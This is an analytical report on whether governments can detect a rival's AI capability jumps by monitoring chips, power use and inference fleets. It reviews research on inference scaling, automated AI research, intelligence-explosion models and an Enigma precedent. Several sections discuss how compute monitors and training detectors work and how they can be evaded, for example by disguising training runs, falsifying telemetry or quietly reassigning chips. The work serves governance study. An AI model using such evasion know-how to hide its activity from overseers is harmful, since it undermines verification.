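Monitors can see most when a developer uses a pretraining breakthrough at scale. If the innovation depends on scale, the developer needs a large fleet of chips, and rivals will generally know where those chips are, but they cannot tell from outside whether a particular run uses the new method. A developer without enough chips would have to acquire more, which could give rivals months or years of notice that it was expanding, but would not tell them why.

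Training also takes time. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that even a company that instantly understood a competitor's innovation would have to start a new training run, which might take three months. A state that had just confirmed its own secret discovery would face a similar delay. Its rivals could use those months only if an inspector or someone else told them that the run had begun and why it mattered.

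The size of the fleet the developer needs also depends on the capability it wants. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) distinguish measures of performance that have a ceiling from those that do not. They imagine two software engineers. One wants a model to complete tasks of a fixed length correctly, where the highest possible score is 100 per cent. As algorithms and chips improve, developers with small budgets approach that ceiling too, and the advantage of a huge training run shrinks. The other engineer wants a model that can handle the longest possible task, so a larger run always helps.

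The same difference applies to security. If a rival needs only a model that can break into one common type of system, a better algorithm could let it build one on a cluster too small for monitors to find. But a rival that needs a model that stays ahead of everyone else's defences will want as many chips as it can get, and monitors will at least know where most of them are.

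## Whether inference-time scaling leaves a physical trace

How visible inference-time scaling is depends mostly on how many problems a developer wants to solve at once.

### How more compute improves an answer

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Using more compute on a problem mostly means generating more tokens. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes three ways to do this. A model can reason for longer before it answers. It can attempt the same problem many times, after which a vote or a checking program selects among the results. Or it can search through partial answers, dropping weak lines of reasoning early and extending promising ones.

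Developers can also run many copies of a model as a team. Anthropic reports that an unreleased version of Claude found a new bound concerning the Riemann zeta function, a central object in number theory. Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. A staff member who is not a mathematician asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens.

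Extra compute does not always help. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a smaller model that uses its run-time compute well can beat a larger one on hard reasoning problems, but the gain depends on the task and on how the system searches for and checks answers. A proof checker can find a correct proof among a thousand attempts, but no such checker exists for a thousand plans to reform an economy. So even an observer who knew how many chips a rival had put on a problem could not tell how well the work was going.

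### How far inference replaces training

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites a rough estimate that ten times as much inference compute improves performance about as much as three to ten times as much pretraining compute. If that rate held over four tenfold increases, 10,000 times as much inference compute would be equivalent to between 81 and 10,000 times as much pretraining compute. In Ord's example, which falls within this range, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might use 10,000 times more inference compute to match one trained with 10²⁷, or 1,000 times as many.

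The rate often does not hold for that long. Ord notes that gains tend to level off after a few tenfold increases in compute, and that getting past that plateau takes substantial research. Companies have been doing that research, and OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

This is a problem for anyone who ranks rivals by the size of their training runs. The smaller model in Ord's example is a factor of ten below the European Union's threshold, and the larger one is a factor of a hundred above it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the European rule, a revoked American order and emerging British practice all set their thresholds by training compute and ignore inference. Training and inference budgets also depend on each other, so *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) chooses the training budget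 together with the number of attempts the model will make at each problem. A developer with a modest training run may be short of chips, or may plan to use a lot of compute for inference later.

Developers may also be able to use inference to train better models. Ord describes a cycle in which a developer uses extra inference to boost a model's performance, trains a new model to match that performance without the extra inference, and repeats. Google DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero improved this way. It searched through thousands of possible continuations before each move, then learned to predict the moves the search had favoured. Within three days it could win 100 games to none against the version that had defeated world champion Lee Sedol. Even with the search switched off, the final model played at a professional level.

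Ord doubts that the method will transfer easily from Go, which has clear rules and an undisputed winner, to language models. As of October 2025, he had not seen any laboratory make it work for them. If one did, it could substantially improve its best model without outsiders knowing. The retrained model would no longer need the extra inference, so the laboratory would avoid much of the running cost, and rivals watching for a large inference fleet might never see one.

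### A few answers or a million workers

Some of the most impressive results of 2026 took little hardware. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 of the 4,000 open mathematical problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each result took between 1 and 20 million tokens and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the cost per result rises to between about $1,100 and $11,000, which is still cheap.

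The Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, took far more tokens. OpenAI's agents resolved it on 5 September, about 88 hours after the company launched the first of them. They produced roughly 130 billion tokens, according to an OpenAI account quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. All 4,000 attempts in October would have needed 80 billion, at 20 million tokens each. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens used on every problem in the September effort would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million.

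The Navier–Stokes effort used 130 billion tokens over 88 hours, or about 410,000 a second. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that one rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can produce about 400,000 tokens a second from Kimi K2.6, a large open model, when requests are short. Very long requests, which are common when agents work on a hard problem, cut that output about fortyfold. The effort would have needed between one rack and about 41, depending on the length of its requests. At Epoch AI's figure of 2.1 kilowatts per chip, 41 racks draw about six megawatts, which is below the ten megawatts at which satellites can reliably spot a site. OpenAI's internal model may take more compute per token than Kimi, so the true figure could be above ten megawatts, though it would still be a tiny part of the company's fleet.

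Small efforts can also matter for security. According to *Notes on the Anthropic cryptographic blogpost*, Claude agents found and verified an attack on a proposed digital-signature scheme in about 60 hours, which cost about $100,000.

A state that wants a large AI workforce needs much more hardware, though estimates of how much vary enormously. Artificial Analysis has a benchmark that replays real coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can support per megawatt at an acceptable speed. Nvidia ran it with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 61,400 agents per megawatt on Nvidia's GB300 chips and 2,600 on the older H200. The table converts these figures into the power different jobs would need.

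| Job | Approximate power |
|---|---|
| The new bound on the zeta function, over a day and a half | 4 kilowatts (two GB200 chips) |
| Navier–Stokes, over 88 hours | 0.15 to 6 megawatts |
| A million coding agents on GB300 chips | 16 megawatts |
| A million coding agents on H200 chips | 385 megawatts |
| A million agents on GB300 chips, each using 100 times as much compute | 1,600 megawatts |

The last row reflects a trade-off that Ord describes. If a model needs 100 times as much inference to reach a given level, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. A government could use its chips to run a huge number of ordinary AI workers or a much smaller number of exceptional ones.

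Customers' bills suggest that even ordinary AI workers can be expensive. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes a programmer whose 100 coding agents cost $13,000 each a month, or about $3,000 each in a cheaper configuration. At the lower price, a million agents would cost $9 billion a quarter. Anthropic spent only slightly more, nearly $10 billion, on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The programmer's bill includes OpenAI's margin, and the agents probably used a model that was more expensive to run than DeepSeek's. Even so, the gap between 16 megawatts and most of a leading company's compute budget is so wide that a site's power is a poor guide to how many AI workers it could run.

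The argument for visibility is therefore strong for a state that wants millions of highly capable workers, but it fails for one that wants a few extraordinary answers. The first state must build or rent a fleet that others can see. Outsiders can also be wrong about when such answers will come. Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noted that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035. Those forecasters could test the company's public models and read published estimates of its chips.

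### Moving chips from customers to research

Even a large workforce need not require new buildings. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 1.74 million H100-equivalents. If the owner of a fleet that size raised the share used for internal research from 10 per cent to 50 per cent, research would go from 174,000 H100-equivalents to 870,000. That increase would equal more than eight sites like Huawei's at Horinger, but satellite images would show no change.

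On the assumptions of Gan's economic model, a fivefold increase in compute would speed research up only about 2.2-fold. Reallocating that compute would also cut everyone else's by 44 per cent, and customers might notice.

Better software and chips could hide part of that cut. Epoch AI reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute, counted in operations, grew only 2.6-fold. Capacity per unit of compute rose about 1.8-fold, which would be almost enough to serve the same customers with 44 per cent less compute. Some of the gain probably came from newer chips, which a fixed fleet would not have. Demand is also growing too fast for a company to hold its service at the current level. The figures also mean that an analyst who counts operations would underestimate how quickly a rival's inference capacity is growing.

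Not every developer can increase its research fivefold by reassigning chips. A company that already gives research half its chips can at most double that work, and Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training, according to Epoch AI. Developers also may not control the compute that cloud partners use to run their models.

A government with the power to requisition chips could give its best laboratory several times as much compute by taking them from advertising systems, smaller developers and ordinary cloud customers, if the country's chips were distributed much as the world's are. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* notes that the leading laboratories do not use most of the world's AI compute. Nvidia alone had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, over seven times OpenAI's fleet. Requisitioning chips would affect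 many companies, so word of it might well get out.

A company can reassign chips quickly, as OpenAI did in August 2026. On 7 August, it restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent over the next week. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the chips this freed, and the total for the workloads OpenAI analysed hardly changed. These chips moved between research projects. Taking chips from paying customers would be harder commercially, but just as hard to detect from outside the building.

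OpenAI's internal use of AI also rose quickly that summer. The company's chart shows the median researcher using about $150 to $165 worth of coding agents a day in July and about $600 by late August. Willison (2026) guesses that staff had gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, a more capable model arrived and internal inference rose almost fourfold within weeks, and the public learned of this only because OpenAI published the figures in September.

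Inference is also easier to spread across sites than training. Ord points out that a large training run benefits from having its chips in one place, while a developer can answer separate requests from separate sites. He expects inference-time scaling to reduce the need for enormous data centres and to make monitoring the largest ones less informative. More companies could supply the compute, so checks on cloud customers would have to cover more providers.

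### What a power meter can tell

An inspector with access to a site can learn more by measuring its electricity supply than a satellite can from overhead. When many chips train a model, they calculate together at high power, then draw less while they exchange results, and the cycle repeats about once a second. When a site is answering customers, requests start and finish all the time, so its power use fluctuates irregularly.

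*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that looks for this beat. The beat's frequency drifts as chips overheat or networks slow down, so the detector tracks it with a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. In tests on five-minute records of simulated power use, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it found at least 96 per cent of training runs whose operators were not trying to hide them. A simpler test for a fixed frequency found 98 per cent when the beat was steady, but only 23 per cent when it drifted moderately.

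The meter has to be on site and take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, so monthly electricity bills or satellite images of the cooling fans would be useless. A 1 per cent false-alarm rate for each five-minute period would mean about three false alarms a day at a site that never trained anything, because a day contains 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the results from a whole day, which reduces false alarms to about one site-day in a thousand. Operators can disguise some training runs, but doing so is usually costly.

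The main weakness is the lack of real data. Power records from large data centres are proprietary, so Kimpson and colleagues used a published model of training and wrote their own model of inference, which they have not checked against a working site. Their detector also responds to the rhythm whatever causes it. Some inference has a similar rhythm, such as running a large batch of tests on a model, and so do some computing jobs unrelated to AI.

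Readings from inside the chips have been tested more on real hardware. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) analyses power, temperature, memory use and similar measures, recorded once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Its program distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. The runs used at most eight chips at a time. An inspector would also need a way to stop the owner from falsifying the readings.

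Neither method shows what inference is used for. A chip is running a finished model whether it is helping a customer write a letter or helping an AI agent design the next model. Such meters could be very useful for a treaty that limited training, but much less useful to a government worried about inference-time scaling, since a site that passed the test could be doing anything a finished model can do.

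Finding out the purpose would require records of who uses the models or what they ask. Ansari reviews twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and finds that fifteen rely on technology that major companies already use. None is adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself.

### How to read an inference build-up

Customer demand probably explains most of the growth in inference. Epoch AI estimates that global capacity to produce tokens is growing about 3.4-fold a year, while demand appears to be growing about tenfold. The demand figures are rough, but demand growing this fast gives companies an obvious reason to buy chips whether or not anyone has made a breakthrough.

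A build-up is weak evidence of a jump in capability, because nearly every serious AI developer is expanding. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival has made a secret breakthrough. It also thinks a rival with a breakthrough would have a 95 per cent chance of expanding its inference fleet, and a rival without one an 80 per cent chance. Seeing the expansion should raise its estimate of a breakthrough only to about 6 per cent. These numbers are invented, but any realistic ones would also raise the estimate only slightly.

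The absence of a build-up is not very reassuring either. At OpenAI, internal use rose within weeks on chips the company already had or was due to receive. A new data centre takes far longer to build, so one built because of a breakthrough would appear long after it.

A build-up is much better evidence of readiness. It shows how many agents a rival could run, or how much compute it could put on one problem, if its models became good enough. For example, DeepSeek plans to build an inference site in Inner Mongolia. Demand for its popular chatbot would explain the plan, but the site would also let the company deploy a better model widely as soon as it had one.

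A developer with far more chips than it needs to serve its customers would be more suspicious. Analysts could compare a developer's chips with its revenue and the traffic it serves, or watch for services that suddenly slow down or ration access. Such comparisons are still crude. Several hundred thousand H100-equivalents could be used for secret research without showing up in a comparison of ChinaTalk's supply-based and demand-based estimates of Chinese compute. The two estimates differ by only about 100,000 H100-equivalents, but the estimate of smuggled chips alone has a range of more than a million.

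## How fast automated AI research could raise capability

AI agents can do AI research on chips already in use, and the algorithms they find can produce better AI, which can then find still better algorithms. If this feedback loop is strong, capability could rise very quickly on chips that rivals have already counted. Otherwise, the boost from automated research would soon fade.

### When the loop sustains itself

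Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up even when the developer hired no more researchers and bought no more chips.

Their test uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent and everything else stays the same. Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ for the amount that research adds to it each month, and C for the capability of the AI. If ε(Ȧ, A) is the elasticity of Ȧ with respect to A, and so on, the acceleration sustains itself when

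ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The first term is the effect of earlier discoveries on later ones. Earlier discoveries can make research easier, but they also use up the easy ideas. The product after the plus sign is the feedback loop through AI, in which efficiency raises capability, which speeds up the search for more efficiency. Its two elasticities multiply because a gain has to pass through both steps.

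The threshold is one because growth is measured as a percentage of the current total. Suppose efficiency doubles. If the sum is 0.8, research adds about 1.7 times as much efficiency each month as before, but the total is twice as large, so the growth rate falls by 13 per cent. If the sum is 1.2, research adds about 2.3 times as much, so the growth rate rises by 15 per cent and the next doubling comes sooner.

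Fully automating AI research would not guarantee an intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably cause one. Cunningham and colleagues disagree, because ideas could get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. In farming and semiconductors, ideas have become harder to find, so those industries have needed ever more research to keep growing at the same rate.

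The loop could also be strong for a while and then weaken. For example, training a model might take two processes that each use half the compute, and AI might be good at improving only one of them. Cutting that process's compute a hundredfold would reduce the total by only about half, and further improvements to it would save almost nothing more. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. Although the acceleration would not last, it could still put a state ahead of its rivals.

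### How close AI is to the threshold

To estimate the strength of the loop, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from dozens of benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Claude Opus 4.8, are one point apart on the index. They assume that total research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling every year, so tripling effort goes with tripling efficiency, which adds about seven points. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to roughly triple research effort again, so each point would have to raise it by about 15 per cent.

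The actual figure seems to be about 9 per cent a point. When Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By April 2026, Anthropic staff estimated in a survey that it made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the model released with the coding agent, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true average gain per point may be lower.

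But an average can hide a rising trend. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those points was worth about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is increasing.

The threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. If efficiency grows 2.1-fold a year, as the MIT team estimates for pretraining, and the other inputs stay the same, each point would have to add about 23 per cent to research effort. If it grows tenfold a year, a published estimate for the whole training process, 7 per cent would be enough, and AI would already have passed the threshold. But research effort may be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If efficiency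 has not sped up to match, each unit of effort is producing less progress and the threshold is higher. The calibration suggests that the threshold is within reach, but the data are too poor to show which side of it AI is on.

A second model, by Tadepalli (2026) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reaches a similar result by a different route. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of compute. Both have to improve quickly. If AI needs little compute but can do only some of the tasks, the people doing the others slow the research down. If it can do almost all of them but needs a lot of compute, a fixed stock of chips supports too few automated researchers.

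Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from published ranges, and the acceleration sustained itself in 49 per cent of them. Those ranges reflect disagreement in the literature rather than known odds, so the 49 per cent figure is not the probability that this will happen. The more robust finding is that running costs are the more likely obstacle, as they were in 80 per cent of the simulations. The acceleration sustained itself in 85 per cent of the fifth of simulations where efficiency improved fastest, and in none of the fifth where it improved most slowly.

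Tadepalli's main estimate of how fast running costs fall relies on the prices of openly available models, so outsiders could not repeat it for a secret model. The price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell about 3.2-fold a year after allowing for better hardware (90 per cent confidence interval 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold).

### How many years of progress in one

Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be slow or soon run out of improvements to find. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate how much progress it would bring. They start from the moment a company fully automates its AI research, replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This gives the company 900 times as much research labour, while its stock of chips stays fixed.

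They estimate that, after full automation, there is about a 60 per cent chance that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 40 per cent chance that it would fit into four months. For ten or more years of progress, the chances are about 20 per cent for one year and about 10 per cent for four months. These estimates do not cover when full automation will happen.

A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace. Davidson and Houlden attribute about half of that progress to more compute and half to better software. With compute fixed, three years of progress would therefore require six years' worth of software progress, equivalent to a thousandfold rise in effective compute. The Huawei site at Horinger, with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, could then do the work of 81 million without new hardware.

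Davidson and Houlden say that guesswork and subjective judgement strongly affect the results. Three inputs matter most:

- **The initial speed-up.** They think full automation would at once make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. This relies on surveys of AI researchers, one of which had only five respondents, on other people's forecasts and on a simple economic model.
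- **The returns to further research.** They think progress would probably (about 60 per cent) keep accelerating after the initial jump. Data on past research support this estimate, but the adjustments for scarce compute and for smarter AI are partly judgement.
- **The distance to the limits of software.** They assume that efficiency could still improve by between 6 and 16 factors of ten, and say that this involves a fair amount of guesswork.

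The three-year result depends heavily on the initial speed-up. If software progress became eight times as fast and didn't accelerate further, a year would bring eight years of software progress, or four years of overall progress. A twofold or threefold initial speed-up would bring much less, unless the loop then accelerated strongly. The ten-year result also requires progress to keep accelerating for a long time before it nears a limit.

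The model leaves out growth in compute, which would probably continue and speed progress up. But Davidson and Houlden also assume that nobody pauses to understand the new systems, check that they are safe or get legal advice, and such pauses would slow progress down. A state that feared losing a race might skip more of these steps than a company with regulators and customers.

The gains might also be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow capabilities than in broad ones. The loop only needs AI to get better at finding algorithms, and a computer can often check the results. That skill might carry over to programming and mathematics long before it helped with messier work. Cyber capabilities, for which late warning helps least, would then come early.

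### Whether a shortage of chips would slow the loop

Automated researchers could produce ideas much faster than a fixed stock of chips could test them. If experiments limit progress, most of the 900-fold increase in labour would be wasted. The shortage of chips would matter much less if researchers could compensate with more careful thought, by choosing better experiments or learning more from small ones.

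Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above one, the inputs are substitutes, and extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below one, they are complements, and extra labour can raise research effort only up to a limit set by the amount of compute. The table shows how research effort would change if labour grew 900-fold and experimental compute stayed the same, assuming the two inputs start with equal weight.

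| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | About 300-fold |
| 1 | 30-fold |
| 0.5 | Twofold |
| 0 | None |

Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of exactly one. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure it. One of their models gave a result matching the top row of the table, and another gave a result roughly matching the bottom row.

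They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined staff and compute between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. In the first model, this strong response to price suggests that compute and labour replace each other easily, with an estimated elasticity of substitution of 2.58.

The second model counts experiments close to the size of the company's main training runs, instead of counting operations. Those runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as each operation became cheaper. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they could not do without the experiments. This model gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable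 from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company and year. They had no data on research compute over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The second estimate could be badly wrong if the true fraction changed, though not if it was constant at some other value. The first estimate fell to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way.

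They do not choose between the models. The first has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, and doing so reversed it. Much depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. Scale-dependent innovations are a reason to think some large tests will remain necessary, though AI researchers might learn to manage with fewer.

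The elasticity determines both how fast a jump in capability would be and how visible. If labour can replace experiments, capability could rise quickly on chips the developer already has, and a developer with a modest fleet could take part if it could run enough agents. If it cannot, progress would be slower, and to speed it up a developer would have to build more data centres or divert chips from its customers. Only states with large fleets could get far. Compute monitoring would therefore work best when progress is slow and governments have the most time anyway, and it would detect the least when progress is fast.

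Even the slow version might not require construction. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, the number of experiments depends on research compute divided by the size of the main training runs, so a developer could run more experiments on the same chips by making its main runs smaller. Rivals who judged it by the size of those runs might think it was falling behind.

More capable AI also earns more money, which pays for more chips, which make AI more capable still. Cunningham and colleagues expect this economic loop to be slower than the one through algorithms. It would also be easier to see, because it would show up in chip sales and building permits.

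### What the laboratories report now

AI does a fast-growing share of the work at leading laboratories. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026) reports that AI systems with only high-level supervision completed 26 per cent of Anthropic's internal research and development in August, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed tasks that would take its staff days.

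The Anthropic figure comes from a list of 378 kinds of task, from designing experiments to repairing a failed training run. According to Globaia, a website that charts trends in AI, the monthly shares from March to August were 1, 3, 12, 14, 22 and 26 per cent. At this level a person makes a general request, Claude does most of the work, and a person approves the result. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but none of it was fully automated.

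Claude also did the rating. Its ratings matched staff ratings exactly 59 per cent of the time and were within one level 97 per cent of the time. Two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35 per cent of the time, so the categories are imprecise, but a rise from 1 to 26 per cent is too large to be only noise.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic from August to October 2026 who interviewed employees and examined scores for unreleased models. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of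 the speed-up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main findings.

The benchmark evidence for this comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Globaia reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. This answers Todd's earlier concern, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that one promising result might reflect an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training compute.

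Most readers cannot check METR's conclusion because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this evidence could help other developers go faster.

### How the measurements fit together

A quarter of the work, a fourfold gain in productivity and a doubling of speed measure different things, so they are not competing answers to the same question.

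The share of work that AI leads does not translate directly into speed. If 26 per cent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, a project would finish about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people still have to check what it does.

Productivity is hard to measure too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers merge about eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa at METR argues in a note that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code plausibly means researchers are more than twice as productive.

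Controlled trials have found much smaller gains, though with older AI and outside the leading laboratories. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025, AI made experienced open-source developers take 19 per cent longer to complete their tasks. In a later trial, some of the same developers took 18 per cent less time with AI and new recruits took 4 per cent less, but neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thinks the true gain could be much higher among the developers and tasks that were missing from the later trial because they had dropped out.

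Faster researchers do not speed up progress by the same factor, since they still wait for experiments. Anthropic estimated in spring 2026 that doubling overall progress would require a productivity gain roughly ten times what it then observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough. Redwood thinks a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about eight times. A true fourfold gain would come close to doubling progress if Redwood is right, but would speed up progress only slightly if Anthropic was right.

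Anthropic later seems to have become less sure. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version of the same report, it gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speedup and said one above twofold was plausible.

One company's progress can also speed up more than the field's. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the speedup fell from 1.9 to 1.4. The lower figure may be more accurate if Anthropic was behind in 2025 and has since been catching up. It may be too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks.

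Public scores fit the milder figure better. On Epoch AI's index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 a year later. That 20-point gain is well below Anthropic's internal rate of 29. Part of the gain came from a jump in November 2026, so anyone checking the public index that summer would have seen a weaker trend.

A change of pace also takes time to show up in the index. If progress sped up from 15 to 29 points a year, scores after six months would be about seven points higher than at the old pace, and the 95 per cent range for Gemini 3 Pro's score was nearly seven points wide. Several models together give a clearer picture than one, but outsiders could still easily take months to recognise that progress had doubled, even if the developer released every model immediately.

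Faster progress also doesn't prove that AI is doing the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, well before AI led much work at Anthropic. That change coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also attributes the acceleration it finds in three of four measures to reasoning models. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so the doubling it reports is in addition to most of that earlier acceleration.

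METR's result does not show that the loop sustains itself either. AI assistance could have doubled the pace once without speeding it up further, which is compatible with a total elasticity below one. If the pace holds, 2027 would bring about two years of progress. If each gain speeds up the next, it would bring four or five, according to AI Futures Project simulations that Globaia cites. The speed-up is too recent for METR to tell which is happening. The theory and the measurement are also not fully independent, because Cunningham and Whitfill worked on both.

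Better data would help, but perhaps not enough. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks may miss how much research AI does in practice, and proposes that companies also report measures such as the share of research spending that goes to compute and equipment. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that new data may not settle the matter, because experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works. An intelligence explosion may therefore be hard to detect in advance or to rule out.

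Even people with the same inside information disagree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR had seen private data, and its staff had spent eleven weeks at the company. An intelligence agency counting a rival's chips would have to make the same judgement without that access.

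## Secret cryptanalytic breakthroughs as a precedent

Governments have tried harder to hide ideas in codebreaking than in almost any other field, and historians can now date some of the secrets. Cryptanalysis, the breaking of ciphers without the key, resembles AI research in that a breakthrough consists of ideas, lets the same machines do far more, and benefits its holder most while nobody else suspects it exists. Its history helps us judge how long a state can hide such an advantage and how soon somebody else finds the same idea. Quick rediscovery would limit the damage from a missed warning, because a state that had made the same discovery would know what its rival might be able to do.

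### Enigma

Enigma was the German armed forces' cipher machine in the Second World War. Each key press sent a current through a plugboard and three rotating wheels, called rotors, and lit up a different letter. In December 1932 Marian Rejewski, a mathematician at the Polish Cipher Bureau, worked out the wiring of the military rotors, helped by documents that a German official had sold to French intelligence. The British also tried, but Dilly Knox, their leading expert on the machine, could not work out how the keyboard connected to the rotors. In July 1939 the Poles told the British and French that the connections were in alphabetical order.

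Besides understanding the machine, the Poles had to find its settings, which the operators changed every day. They had built six devices to search for the settings, one for each possible order of the three rotors. In December 1938 the Germans began choosing three rotors from a set of five, which allowed 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 orders. Poland would have needed ten times as many devices and could not afford them, which is one reason it shared the secret.

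Alan Turing's British machine, the bombe, tested settings against a guess at part of the message. Each order of the rotors had 26³ = 17,576 positions, and setting up a bombe and running through them took about 20 minutes. One bombe would have needed 20 hours to try all 60 orders for one network's daily key, and the Germans used many networks. By the end of the war Britain had built more than 200 bombes and the US Navy more than 100. About 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, and its outstations.

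Germany never discovered any of this. The Allies disguised what they knew, for instance by sending a reconnaissance aircraft to be seen near a convoy they had already located from its messages. German investigators looked for spies instead. The navy was worried enough to add a fourth rotor to its U-boats' machines in February 1942, and Bletchley could not read their messages for ten months. After the war, Allied interrogators learned that German cipher specialists had understood how someone might break Enigma but had not believed anyone would build enough machinery to do it. People watching AI, by contrast, can see the machinery but not what its owner is doing with it.

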